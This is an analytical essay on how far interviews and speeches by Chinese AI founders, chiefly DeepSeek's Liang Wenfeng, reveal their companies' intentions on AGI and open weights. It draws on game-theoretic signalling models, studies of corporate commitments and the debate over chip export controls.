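# Reading Chinese AI founders' interviews and speeches as evidence of intent

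## The founders, what they say and what analysts want to learn from it

Outsiders who want to know what China's AI companies intend to do often turn to what the founders have said in magazine interviews, at conferences, and to officials and investors. The record is thin, and thinnest for the best-known founder, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou. He had given two known press interviews when DeepSeek became world news in January 2025 with a cheap and powerful model that triggered a sell-off in technology shares. Both were with Waves (暗涌), a Chinese business publication, in 2023 and 2024. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story from that January carried by Fidelity, mentions the two interviews and adds that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for an interview.

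Foreign accounts of the company drew heavily on those two conversations. Fortune (2025) explained DeepSeek's preference for research over products with a line from the 2024 interview, in which Liang complained that Chinese technology firms had spent thirty years making money and ignoring innovation. Two days later, a second Fortune article (2025) described his management style and took from the same interview the remark that nobody on the team needs a push. Writers found little other material, and in May 2025 a Bloomberg podcast, which NDTV published as *Who Is The Mysterious Founder Of China's DeepSeek* (2025), still reported that very little was known about him. Foreign writers were therefore using an interview with a Chinese business magazine, given when few people abroad had heard of DeepSeek, to answer questions that the interviewer had mostly not asked.

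### The speakers

Liang, born in 1985, studied at Zhejiang University and built High-Flyer, one of China's largest quantitative hedge funds (funds that trade by mathematical models). He started DeepSeek out of High-Flyer in 2023, and the fund financed it until June 2026, when DeepSeek first took outside capital. A second round followed in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the resulting valuation at about $91.7 billion, while Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s wealth hits $55 billion after fresh funding* (2026) puts it at about $86 billion. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Is Now Worth $55 Billion*, reports that Liang's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4% and that preparations are under way for a possible listing in 2027. Liang still avoids the conference circuit and has never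 appeared live on Chinese television, according to The Economist's *China’s mysterious new billionaires are conquering the world* (2026). The fullest later record of his views is a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, which DeepSeek did not confirm, according to Feng (2026) in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in early 2023. He had studied at Tsinghua University and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he did well-known work on language models. Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, first became popular for handling very long texts. The company raised more than $1.3 billion in 2024 from Tencent, Alibaba and others, then cut its advertising and returned to developing frontier models after DeepSeek's advance. It released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Caixin Global,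 which gives this history, reports that Moonshot is valued at $50 billion before new investment and is preparing to list in Hong Kong. Yang holds about 51.8% of the Chinese operating company. He also rarely gives interviews, and he has no public social media account.

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, has at least two spokesmen. Zhang Peng is chief executive, and Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who once taught Yang, is chief scientist. Caixin's *【商圈】智谱三杰* (2026) lists the chairman, Liu Debing, alongside them as one of the company's three leading men. The company came out of Tsinghua's computer science department in 2019. It had raised around $1.25 billion by mid-2025, partly from state-backed funds, and in January 2026 it became the first Chinese developer of AI models to go public, listing in Hong Kong. Zhang was still speaking for it at a forum in Changsha in November 2026. Tang addresses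 the staff as well as the public, and TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports on an internal letter of his from July 2026.

Useful contrasts come from Yan Junjie of MiniMax, Robin Li of the search company Baidu, Eddie Wu of Alibaba, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI and Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan.

How well a leader's words predict what his company will do depends partly on whether he can make the company follow them. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings, found that DeepSeek's June round left the votes with Liang, apart from a small stake held by a national AI fund. DeepSeek will therefore probably try to do what Liang intends. At Zhipu, eight shareholders acting together control 30.2%, and public investors can sell if they dislike what they hear. Zhang's statements may therefore be a weaker guide to what Zhipu will do,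 even if he is entirely candid about his intentions.

### AGI and open weights

Analysts read these men mainly for what they say on two subjects. One is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that a person can do. The founders use the term loosely. Tang once wrote on his website that his mission was "teaching machines to think like humans", according to a Wall Street Journal profile carried by To Vima. Liang did not define AGI for Waves in 2024, but he named the directions on which DeepSeek was betting: first mathematics and code, as closed systems in which a machine can check its own answers and so teach itself, then multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text) and natural language. Zhang gave a different list in Changsha. *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (王, 何 and colleagues, 2026) records four tasks he considers unsolved on the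 way to general intelligence: long and open-ended jobs such as software development, systems of agents that divide work among themselves, models that train themselves entirely, and safety governance.

These descriptions may all refer to the same eventual machine, but the founders could still build different things next year. An analyst who only counts how often a founder says "AGI" will miss this.

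Governments care about the aim of building AGI because such a system would affect both economic growth and military power. Existing models already cause some alarm. After Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software, some Chinese officials likened it to a nuclear weapon of the AI era, according to To Vima. Rival laboratories have a more practical reason to care. A Chinese competitor that wants to sell applications will use today's models and compete on price, whereas one that wants to build AGI will spend its scarce chips on the next model and may reach AGI first.

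The other subject is openness. Training an AI model sets the values of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Chinese speakers usually call this "open source" (开源), although the companies often keep back the training data and code, without which nobody can repeat the training. O'Brien (2026) writes in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* that supporters expect openness to promote innovation, while critics fear what people will do with powerful models once they are public. A company cannot call back weights that others have downloaded, but it can keep its next model to itself, so it decides whether to be open separately for each release.

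Rival labs lose customers to such releases but also learn from them. O'Brien reports that the American maker of the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged building a product on Moonshot's K2.5. In China, Moonshot's later models used designs that DeepSeek had invented or proven, and DeepSeek adopted a training technique that Moonshot had improved.

Beijing has reasons both to support open models and to restrict them. Industry observers told a contributor to the World Economic Forum (2025) that DeepSeek's success had strengthened the state's enthusiasm for open source as a hedge against dependence on foreign platforms. Popa (2026) reports in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that by July 2026 the government was weighing limits on overseas access to China's best open models, just as Tang was arguing publicly that security comes from openness. A founder who promises to stay open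 may therefore be sincere and still not control the decision.

### Ambition, plan, forecast and commitment

Intent is what a leader means to do, as distinct from what he hopes for, expects or has promised. One interview will usually contain all four, and a single answer often mixes two. Liang's 2024 interview with Waves has a clear example of each. The English wording comes from *Deepseek*, the ChinaTalk newsletter's annotated translation of the whole interview.

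"Our destination is AGI", Liang told Waves when the interviewer asked why DeepSeek designed its own model architecture instead of copying Meta's Llama. This is an ambition with no date or next step, so no single event, such as a failed model or a consumer app, can refute it. A long run of choices to put chips and researchers into something else would be evidence against it. Testing an ambition therefore takes years and requires budget information that a private company seldom gives out.

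A plan describes what the company will do on the way to its goal. "Our focus will remain on foundational models and cutting-edge innovation", Liang said, leaving other firms to build products on top. An analyst can compare that with what DeepSeek released and whom it hired over the following year or two. But a departure from a plan is poor evidence of bad faith, because sensible people change plans when circumstances change. Liang also left himself room to do so, adding that nothing would stop DeepSeek from working on applications if needed.

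The qualifications in a founder's answer matter as much as the plan. Asked about raising money, Liang said DeepSeek had no financing plans "in the short term". ChinaTalk left out that time limit in the introduction to its translation, writing that the company "has no plans to fundraise". DeepSeek took its first outside money nearly two years later, which looks like a reversal of the shortened version but is hardly surprising given what Liang said.

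Asked how long it would take to reach AGI, Liang replied, "It could be two, five, or ten years", and in any case within our lifetimes. A forecast is tested by events rather than by the speaker's behaviour, so if AGI arrives late, Liang was wrong about the technology but not necessarily insincere about pursuing it. The forecast is also very hard to get wrong, since its dates run from 2026 to 2034, counting from July 2024, and the reference to a lifetime extends it by decades. It does offer weak evidence of intent, because a man who thinks AGI may be five years off has a reason to fund research now that a man who expects it in fifty does not.

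The commitment is the shortest of the four. The interviewer observed that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed models, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. Liang replied, "We will not change to closed source." A single act can break this kind of promise, which makes it much easier to check than an ambition. If DeepSeek withheld the weights of its main model, that would immediately cast doubt on the promise.

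Even so, the analyst has to decide beforehand what would count as a breach, including whether the promise covers every model or only the flagship, and whether a six-month delay would break it. Liang's next sentence adds to the ambiguity by explaining that having a strong technical ecosystem "first" is more important. That could be a reason for staying open for good, or it could describe a stage after which the reason might lapse. The interviewer did not follow up on it.

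The plan and the commitment both use "will" in English, so grammar doesn't distinguish them. The commitment is a promise mainly because of the question it answered. The interviewer had described a specific betrayal, and Liang ruled it out. An analyst who quotes the answer alone leaves out the context that shows this.

### Who reads the statements, and for what

Much of this material nevertheless circulates as isolated quotations. Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026), an entry in a directory for analysts, lists lines from the 2024 interview in Chinese and English under the heading "In their words", each with its source and month. In one, Liang says that Chinese AI cannot remain a follower forever. He was answering a business question about what DeepSeek was betting on if a technical lead rarely lasts, but quoted alone, the line sounds like a national manifesto. The directory is still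 useful because readers can compare the English with the original Chinese and trace each line to its source.

Newsletter writers and directory editors supply the quotations, and journalists and policy researchers use them to explain what a company is for. Officials read them too. Premier Li Qiang hosted Liang at a symposium in Beijing on the government's draft work report on 20 January 2025, and within a week the state broadcaster CGTN profiled him in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025). People in Washington and Silicon Valley ask how the Chinese laboratories progressed so quickly, whether they copied American models and whether the United States should ban their products, according to the profile in To Vima.

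Most of these readers want to know whether the company is really aiming at AGI, but for different reasons. A policy researcher may be trying to judge how hard China is racing. An investor wants to know how the race will affect his returns, and he can ask the founder directly. In May 2026, Liang repeatedly told prospective investors that AGI remained the goal, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

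Whether DeepSeek will stay open matters most to the people who build on its models, who want to know if the next version will be free to download. Some of the investors at Liang's meeting had the opposite worry and pressed him on how the company could make much money while giving away its secrets.

The hardest question to answer from interviews is whom the company serves. Liang told Waves that AI should be affordable for everyone, that China should contribute to technology instead of free-riding on others, and that what matters in the end is a more efficient society. These remarks are compatible with one another and with almost anything DeepSeek might do, so a reader in Washington can focus on the second while a developer in Nairobi focuses on the first.

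Ownership records are more definite here. In figures from August 2026, WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, none of which appears on the direct share register, and put the state's share of DeepSeek at 0.28%. Yicai Global found in registration records that two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, joined DeepSeek's second funding round in November. WireScreen cautions that ownership is not the same as control. A district asset office that holds a tenth of a percent of Moonshot through a fund probably has no say in which model Yang trains next.

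## When a statement is evidence of intent

Ownership filings are fairly hard to fake, but a founder can say almost anything in an interview. In probability theory, a statement is evidence of an intent only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it without that intent. A remark that every founder makes, whatever he intends, should therefore not change a reader's view of a founder's intent, even when the founder is sincere.

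### The arithmetic of belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports the conclusion that a founder has a given intent. It is the probability that he would make the statement if he had the intent, divided by the probability that he would make it if he did not.

Take an invented case. An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain founder puts research before profit, which is odds of 3 to 7. The founder then pledges in a magazine that research will come first. The analyst guesses that 90% of founders who mean this would say it, and that 60% of those who do not would say it too, because it pleases recruits. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the analyst multiplies the odds by it:

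3 : 7 × 1.5 = 4.5 : 7, a probability of 4.5 / 11.5, or about 39%.

Suppose the founder had instead turned down a lucrative contract to free his chips for an experimental model. The analyst guesses that half of the research-minded founders would do this and only 5% of the others, a ratio of 10:

3 : 7 × 10 = 30 : 7, a probability of 30 / 37, or about 81%.

When a statement is nearly obligatory, its absence can be stronger evidence than its presence. On the same guesses, 90% of sincere founders and 60% of the rest would make the pledge, so 10% and 40% would leave it out. The ratio for a founder who leaves it out is therefore 0.25, which lowers the analyst's estimate that the founder is sincere from 30% to just under 10%.

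Repeating a pledge adds much less evidence than it seems to. A founder who has made the pledge once will almost certainly make it again, whether or not he means it, so the later pledges have likelihood ratios close to 1. An analyst who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each of five interviews would reach about 76%, which is too high.

The 60% is the difficult number because the analyst has to guess it. Nobody has counted how often Chinese founders who are not especially devoted to research say that they are. Writing the guess down is still useful, since two analysts who disagree about a founder often turn out to disagree about this number.

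### Why cheap talk can still inform

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can still be informative when the sender has nothing to gain from misleading the listener. In its example, a job applicant, Sally, tells an employer about her ability, and the employer has a demanding post and an easy one to fill. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong post, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding post pays better and nobody can easily check her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

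Most real speakers are somewhere between these cases and want to exaggerate a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such a speaker can be believed only if he is vague. In their model, he reports a range that contains the true value rather than the value itself.

In an invented example, a founder devotes some share of his chips to research, listeners consider every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, and he wants them to believe a figure ten points above the true one. If he could name an exact figure, he would inflate it, and listeners would learn to discount it. But if he has only two phrases, "mainly products" for a share below 30% and "serious about research" for anything higher, listeners will guess the middle of each range, 15% for the first phrase and 65% for the second. A founder at 29% wants them to believe 39%. The honest phrase produces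 a guess 24 points too low and the dishonest one a guess 26 points too high, so he tells the truth. With these numbers, no set of three phrases would keep him honest, and if he wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no set of two would either.

So a vague answer can be the most a speaker can credibly say. Liang's forecast of AGI in "two, five, or ten years" may be vague for this reason, though he might have said the same thing if he were simply uncertain.

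Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements about what the speaker will do. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if their belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. Liang's promise not to go closed source fails the first test, because a founder who secretly planned to close next year would still want developers to build on his models this year. It partly passes the second, because developers and researchers who trust the promise arrange their work around open releases, and he could lose them if he breaks it. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a message that passes only the second test should persuade nobody. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that such talk has a considerable effect in practice.

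### Costly signals and indices

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the classic account of how an act can persuade when words cannot. In his example, less able workers produce 1 unit and able workers produce 2, but employers cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he does not enrol. An able worker spends only 0.75 for the same gain, so he enrols, and education separates the two groups even if it teaches them nothing.

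An act, however expensive, is evidence of a founder's intent only if founders with other aims would be less willing to do it. Spending heavily on chips doesn't distinguish a founder who wants to do research from one who wants to sell a chatbot, because both need chips. Turning away customers to keep those chips for research would be better evidence, because it would hurt a profit-minded founder more.

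*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, describes the two signaling mechanisms generally known in that field, sinking costs and tying hands, and credits them to James Fearon. A person sinks costs by giving something up now, whatever happens later, and ties his hands by arranging to lose something later if he backs down. Publishing a model's weights is mostly a sunk cost, since the company permanently gives up exclusive use of that model. A contract that obliged the company to publish its next model would tie its hands. A promise in an interview ties its hands only to the extent that listeners' anger would hurt the company if it broke the promise.

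Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes signals as statements of intention that an actor can make easily, and indices as evidence that is too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder equates the two with cheap talk and costly signals. The match is close, but an index, unlike a costly signal, need not be meant for anyone. A founder's ease with the details of a training run may be an index of how he spends his days, and so may the list of people he hires. An index loses its value once the speaker learns that others are watching it and finds an easy way to produce it.

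Interpreting an index also requires a theory. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, gives the example of unrest inside a rival state. Observers who believe governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat the unrest as a warning, while others will ignore it. Similarly, a founder's hiring of young graduates shows a long research horizon only to someone who thinks long-term research needs them; others may see it as a way to save on salaries.

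Yarhi-Milo also used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders often gave more weight to vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings, than to actions that involved real sacrifice or risk, which in theory are better evidence of intent. Readers of founders' interviews probably do something similar, because a long conversation in which a founder describes his curiosity is easier to remember than a shareholder register.

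### Speaking to two audiences at once

A founder can rarely be sure that only one kind of listener will hear him. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives a simple model of this situation. A speaker knows which of two things is true, but his two listeners do not, and each acts on what she believes. His payoff is the sum of what he gets from each listener's action.

A founder knows whether they put research or profit first, but a recruit and an investor do not. The founder's incentive to be honest with each listener is how much better off the founder is if that listener believes the truth rather than the opposite. If this number is negative, the founder is tempted to lie.

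In private, a founder's statements can be honest only if neither a profit-first nor a research-first founder would gain by lying to the listener. If the profit-first founder would lie, he says the same thing as the research-first founder, and the listener learns nothing from either. In public, the founder has to tell both listeners the same thing, so honesty requires only that neither kind of founder would gain by lying once the effects of both listeners' responses are added together.

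The table shows the five possible cases with invented numbers. In each pair, the first number is for the research-first founder and the second is for the profit-first founder.

| Case | Recruit | Investor | Sum | Where honest talk can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | Anywhere |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, 1 | 2, 4 | With the recruit alone, or in public |
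| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Only in public |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 3 | −2, 4 | Only with the recruit alone |
| No communication | 3, −3 | −1, 1 | 2, −2 | Nowhere |

With one-sided discipline, the founder would like investors to think he is after profit, but he is honest with them when recruits are also listening, because he loses more by misleading recruits, who would quit on discovering the truth. With subversion, the investor matters more, so a founder who would be frank with a recruit over dinner tells a public audience what investors like to hear. Farrell and Gibbons give the everyday example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the subject will read it.

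Mutual discipline is surprising because a founder who would lie to either listener alone tells the truth to both together. Farrell and Gibbons suggest a firm that wants bond raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Such opposite temptations make a speaker honest only if the truth determines which audience he most wants to please. In the bottom row, the founder also wants recruits to believe he favors research and investors to believe he favors profit, but both kinds of founder care more about the recruit, so both claim to favor research.

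That condition may hold, roughly, for recruits and investors. A founder who really intends to do research needs more exceptional researchers than one who intends to sell products. But both need money for chips, which weakens the effect.

Beijing and Washington are harder to account for. A founder of either kind needs the tolerance of the Chinese authorities, so he gains by praising national self-reliance whatever he intends, and the praise has a likelihood ratio near 1. But he also has a reason to avoid talk of national purpose, since it may encourage American officials to restrict his products or his supply of chips. He now has to weigh what he could gain or lose with four audiences instead of two. If Beijing's reaction matters most to every kind of founder, the public speech will suit Beijing and reveal little about his intent, however many other people are listening.

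The audience also changes over time. When Liang spoke to Waves in 2024, he had little reason to expect American officials to study his answers. Since January 2025 he has had to expect it, even when he speaks in Chinese. The same sentence would therefore have a different likelihood ratio in each period.

A founder may do even better by saying nothing. In another of Farrell and Gibbons' examples, a boss has one promotion to offer and two candidates, each of whom will leave if she learns that the other will get it. Both stay as long as they can't tell whom he will choose. A founder whom recruits see as a scientist and investors see as a businessman is in a similar position, because any clear statement would drive one group away. Liang's avoidance of interviews is consistent with this motive, but also with shyness.

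The model leaves out reputation, which matters to people who speak in public year after year. Its results also depend on there being only two possible truths. Farrell and Gibbons prove that a speaker with reason to be honest to each listener alone has reason to be honest to both together, but McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found exceptions when the speaker could be one of three types. The general idea has some laboratory support. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had people play such games and found that adding a second audience changed what the speaker communicated to the first.

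### Preference falsification

In all these models, a speaker distorts the truth to get something from a listener. The economist Timur Kuran described a more diffuse pressure in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for when people publicly misstate what they privately want because of what others would think or do. This goes further than keeping quiet, since the speaker professes a view he does not hold.

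The stronger the pressure to say something, the more people will say it without having the intent, and the closer the statement's likelihood ratio comes to 1. Unanimity under such pressure is therefore poor evidence of intent. If every founder at a forum supports open source, their agreement shows that the position is safe to express there.

Kuran's work also explains why a whole group can suddenly change what it says in public. Suppose ten founders privately doubt that AGI is near. One will say so regardless of what the others do. Two will speak once two others have, the next once three have, and so on up to a founder who waits for all nine. The first founder speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. But if one of the two founders who were waiting for two others becomes willing to speak after only one, he speaks, then the next does, and soon all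 ten are expressing doubts. To an outsider, the industry would seem to be losing faith, although no founder's opinion of AGI has changed.

A founder's hidden view is not always more sinister than his stated one. He may exaggerate his patriotism for officials at home or play it down for customers abroad. He may also say the expected thing because he believes it.

### What studies of corporate promises have measured

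Researchers have compared what companies say with what they do, mostly outside AI. *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) examines climate promises in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by the 1,543 companies in the MSCI World index of large listed firms. The researchers used a language model, ClimateBERT, to find each climate commitment and separate the specific ones, with numbers attached, from the vague ones. Their cheap talk index is the share of commitments that are vague.

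Bingler and colleagues found that, over the decade, commitments rose by nearly 20% and cheap talk by almost 80%. Among financial firms, commitments rose by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary disclosure framework talked more vaguely. Those that an investor campaign had targeted talked less vaguely, which fits the idea that an attentive audience can discipline a speaker.

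It is less certain that firms with vaguer statements also behaved worse. In slides from an earlier stage of the work, Bingler and colleagues reported that firms with a higher index had faster growth in total emissions from 2017 to 2020, but they found no significant link from 2010 to 2020. "Cheap talk" also has a narrower meaning here than in game theory, where it would include a promise to cut emissions 40% by 2040 if the company could make it without spending or risking anything. The index would count that promise as specific.

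Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026), in *Measuring climate credibility?*, are more cautious about what such a gap means. Using data on 2,707 public firms from 2010 to 2021, they divided each firm's growth in emissions by how often its executives had talked about climate the year before. They warn that this ratio measures neither honesty nor intent. A firm can cut its emissions by selling a dirty factory, or raise them by growing, even if it emits less per unit of output. Similarly, an AI company may release fewer models than its founder suggested because he changed his mind or because the company ran out of chips.

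*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to this report's subject. It examines the 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting their weights from theft. The team broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, using the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

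The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes yield 17%.) They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, partly because several companies made no models that generate either and so met the promise without doing anything.

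The 53% reflects the public evidence Wang and colleagues found, so it isn't the chance that an AI company keeps its word. A zero means only that they found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. A score of one also doesn't show that the promise made a difference, since the company might have done the same without signing. The study can't show how much a promise is worth as evidence, because it doesn't compare signatories with similar companies that promised nothing.

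Other differences also make it hard to apply these rates to Liang, Yang or Zhang. None of the 16 signatories is Chinese, and the MSCI World index, which covers developed markets, excludes mainland China. Both studies also used documents that a company prepares and approves, and annual reports carry legal risk. A founder answering a journalist speaks for himself, often without notes, and may be franker or more careless. Private Chinese laboratories publish little about their internal practices, so a study of the same design would probably record more zeros, and each zero would be less informative.

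Beijing's influence over open releases makes the comparison even less clear, because a founder might keep an insincere promise of openness for years if the state rewarded it. An analyst who wants a likelihood ratio for a particular founder will have to estimate it from that founder's dated statements and later conduct, which for most of these men cover only about three years.

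## Long interviews with Chinese technology media

Many of those dated statements come from long interviews in China's technology press. A reporter talks with a founder for two hours or more, then publishes an edited transcript with a long introduction, often on the messaging app WeChat. The founder has room to explain himself, and the reporter usually knows the industry well enough to ask good questions. But readers rarely learn what the reporter cut or whether the founder checked the text before it ran. Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News, who interviewed Yang Zhilin in February 2024, told readers she had changed some of the wording to make it easier to read.

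The introductions are usually admiring. A founder who seldom speaks can choose his interviewer, so a reporter who wants another interview has a reason to be kind. In 2024 Waves, an imprint of the business news group 36Kr, introduced Liang Wenfeng as a "technological idealist", in ChinaTalk's translation, and as one of the few people in Chinese technology who put right and wrong before profit and loss. It also quoted praise for his "terrifying ability to learn" from unnamed industry insiders and DeepSeek researchers, who worked for him. Readers therefore get a flattering picture of Liang before his first answer.

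The questions are often tougher than the introductions. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the earlier of the two Waves interviews, Yu (2023) told Liang that his chips burned money and that some people thought his hedge fund talked about AI only to draw attention to its other business. Liang answered that the fund no longer raised much money from the public. Yu then moved on, as interviewers in this genre tend to do after one challenge.

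The readers of these interviews include people the founder wants to hire or raise money from. In that first interview, Liang said that DeepSeek, which had only just been named, still wanted more staff and that he was talking to possible funders. He said he was looking for passionate people with solid basic skills. His praise of curiosity is therefore weak evidence of intent, since it would have appealed to researchers whatever his plans were.

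He also told Yu that basic research earns a very low return and that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the work. This is better evidence, because a founder who mainly wanted to sell products would have been reluctant to say it in front of venture capitalists. Liang could risk putting them off, though, because High-Flyer was already paying for the research.

### What Liang argued

Liang began his case for pursuing AGI by telling Yu that human thinking may be a process of weaving language in one's head. If so, an AI with human-like intelligence might develop from a language model, and DeepSeek would start there and add vision later. He said this research needs more computing power and better people than replication does. A company can reproduce a known model in a few training runs from published papers and open code, but research takes many experiments and comparisons.

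By July 2024 Liang had a numerical argument for original work. He estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their design and training methods were weaker. They might also need twice as much data to learn the same amount, which would double the computing power again. Together these gaps would mean using about four times the computing power for an equal result. Liang considered the design of Meta's Llama two generations out of date, so he wanted DeepSeek to close the gaps itself rather than copy Llama.

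This tells an analyst more than the word "AGI" does, because it implies that DeepSeek should put effort into model architecture. The company had already done so with V2, released two months earlier. According to the magazine, V2's new form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another) cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. Liang was therefore partly explaining a past success, and people tend to find good reasons for their successes afterwards.

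In 2023, Yu asked Liang how to tell believers in AI from speculators. Liang replied that believers are more likely to buy chips in bulk or sign a long contract with a cloud provider, while speculators rent for short periods. As with education in Spence's job-market model, a long commitment costs a speculator more than a believer. High-Flyer looks like a believer by this test, because it invested 1 billion yuan in a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

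The purchase is less useful for distinguishing an AGI laboratory from an ambitious hedge fund. Liang told Yu that trading alone would have required only a few chips. But *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that firms like High-Flyer often run their own data centres to develop trading strategies. High-Flyer could therefore have expected to use at least some of the chips for trading.

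Liang argued in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary lead, and that the lasting advantage is the team, which learns as it works and which competitors can't copy. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by open-sourcing its work and publishing papers, and that technical people take pride in seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and said it earned the company respect and made it attractive. The interviewer asked how such a quiet firm would remain the first choice of talented people. Liang, whose readers included such people, answered that they are drawn to the hardest problems.

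Liang thus gave DeepSeek a selfish reason to stay open, which makes the policy more credible as long as good researchers are scarce and care about open work. It also makes the releases weaker evidence of idealism, because a founder with no ideals would publish too if the company really lost nothing by it. The magazine portrays Liang as putting principle before advantage, which is in some tension with his own explanation, in which the two mostly coincide. His position had also hardened since 2023, when he spoke of sharing most of DeepSeek's training results and combining this with commercial business. In 2024 he ruled out going closed.

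Because there are so few interviews, writers can easily count one twice. CSIS quotes Liang on High-Flyer's computing power from "a 2023 interview" and then from "another 2023 interview", but both passages match answers in the May 2023 conversation with Yu. A reader might take the second quote as independent support for the first.

### The sentence about chips

One sentence from the 2024 interview entered the American debate over export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. When the interviewer asked about financing plans and a rumoured stock market listing, Liang said he had no such plans in the short term. He added that money had "never been the problem" for DeepSeek, and that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

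Supporters of the export controls took this as an admission that the controls worked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) appeared ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed investors. It quotes the sentence as a clear sign that chips were DeepSeek's "primary bottleneck" and that the bottleneck was tightening. It also calls the interview recent, though Liang gave it before DeepSeek released R1 or V3, the large model on which R1 was built. The Diplomat (2025) reported that proponents were citing Liang's acknowledgement as evidence of the policy's success, while DeepSeek's progress was leading others to doubt that the policy could last.

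The claim had become broader by September 2025, when the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wrote that Chinese "tech founders" had explicitly named export controls, "not money or engineers", as the main brake on growth and innovation (FDD, 2025). This resembles Liang's sentence, but it attributes the claim to more than one founder and adds engineers.

Critics of the controls drew the opposite lesson from the same shortage. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that "scarcity fosters innovation", and that the controls directly led Chinese companies to create training methods that use computing power very efficiently. On this view, the shortage Liang complained about had made his company good.

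RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replies that American laboratories also look constantly for efficiencies, because their computing budgets are limited. A shortage of computing power may encourage economical methods, but it also limits the experiments researchers can run to find them and the scale at which they can apply them. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes "some truth" to the idea that necessity is the mother of invention, but adds that nobody thinks OpenAI or Meta would do better with a tenth of their chips.

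The supporters are probably right that the controls constrained Liang. Few Americans were listening to him in 2024, so he had little hope of changing American policy by complaining. The timing also fits. According to CSIS, the first controls, in October 2022, had left Nvidia free to sell China the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections to other chips. The US government restricted the H800 too in October 2023, nine months before the interview.

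But "primary bottleneck" is stronger than the rest of the interview supports. Liang also said that what China lacked for innovation was confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He said that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use chips from the training cluster without approval, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage for everyday experiments, though there might still have been too few chips for a very large training run. "Never" is doubtful too, because a year earlier he had been looking for funders and had found venture capitalists reluctant. In another English version of Yu's 2024 interview, Liang says that the problem "we are facing" is the embargo, which sounds more like a current difficulty than a settled ranking.

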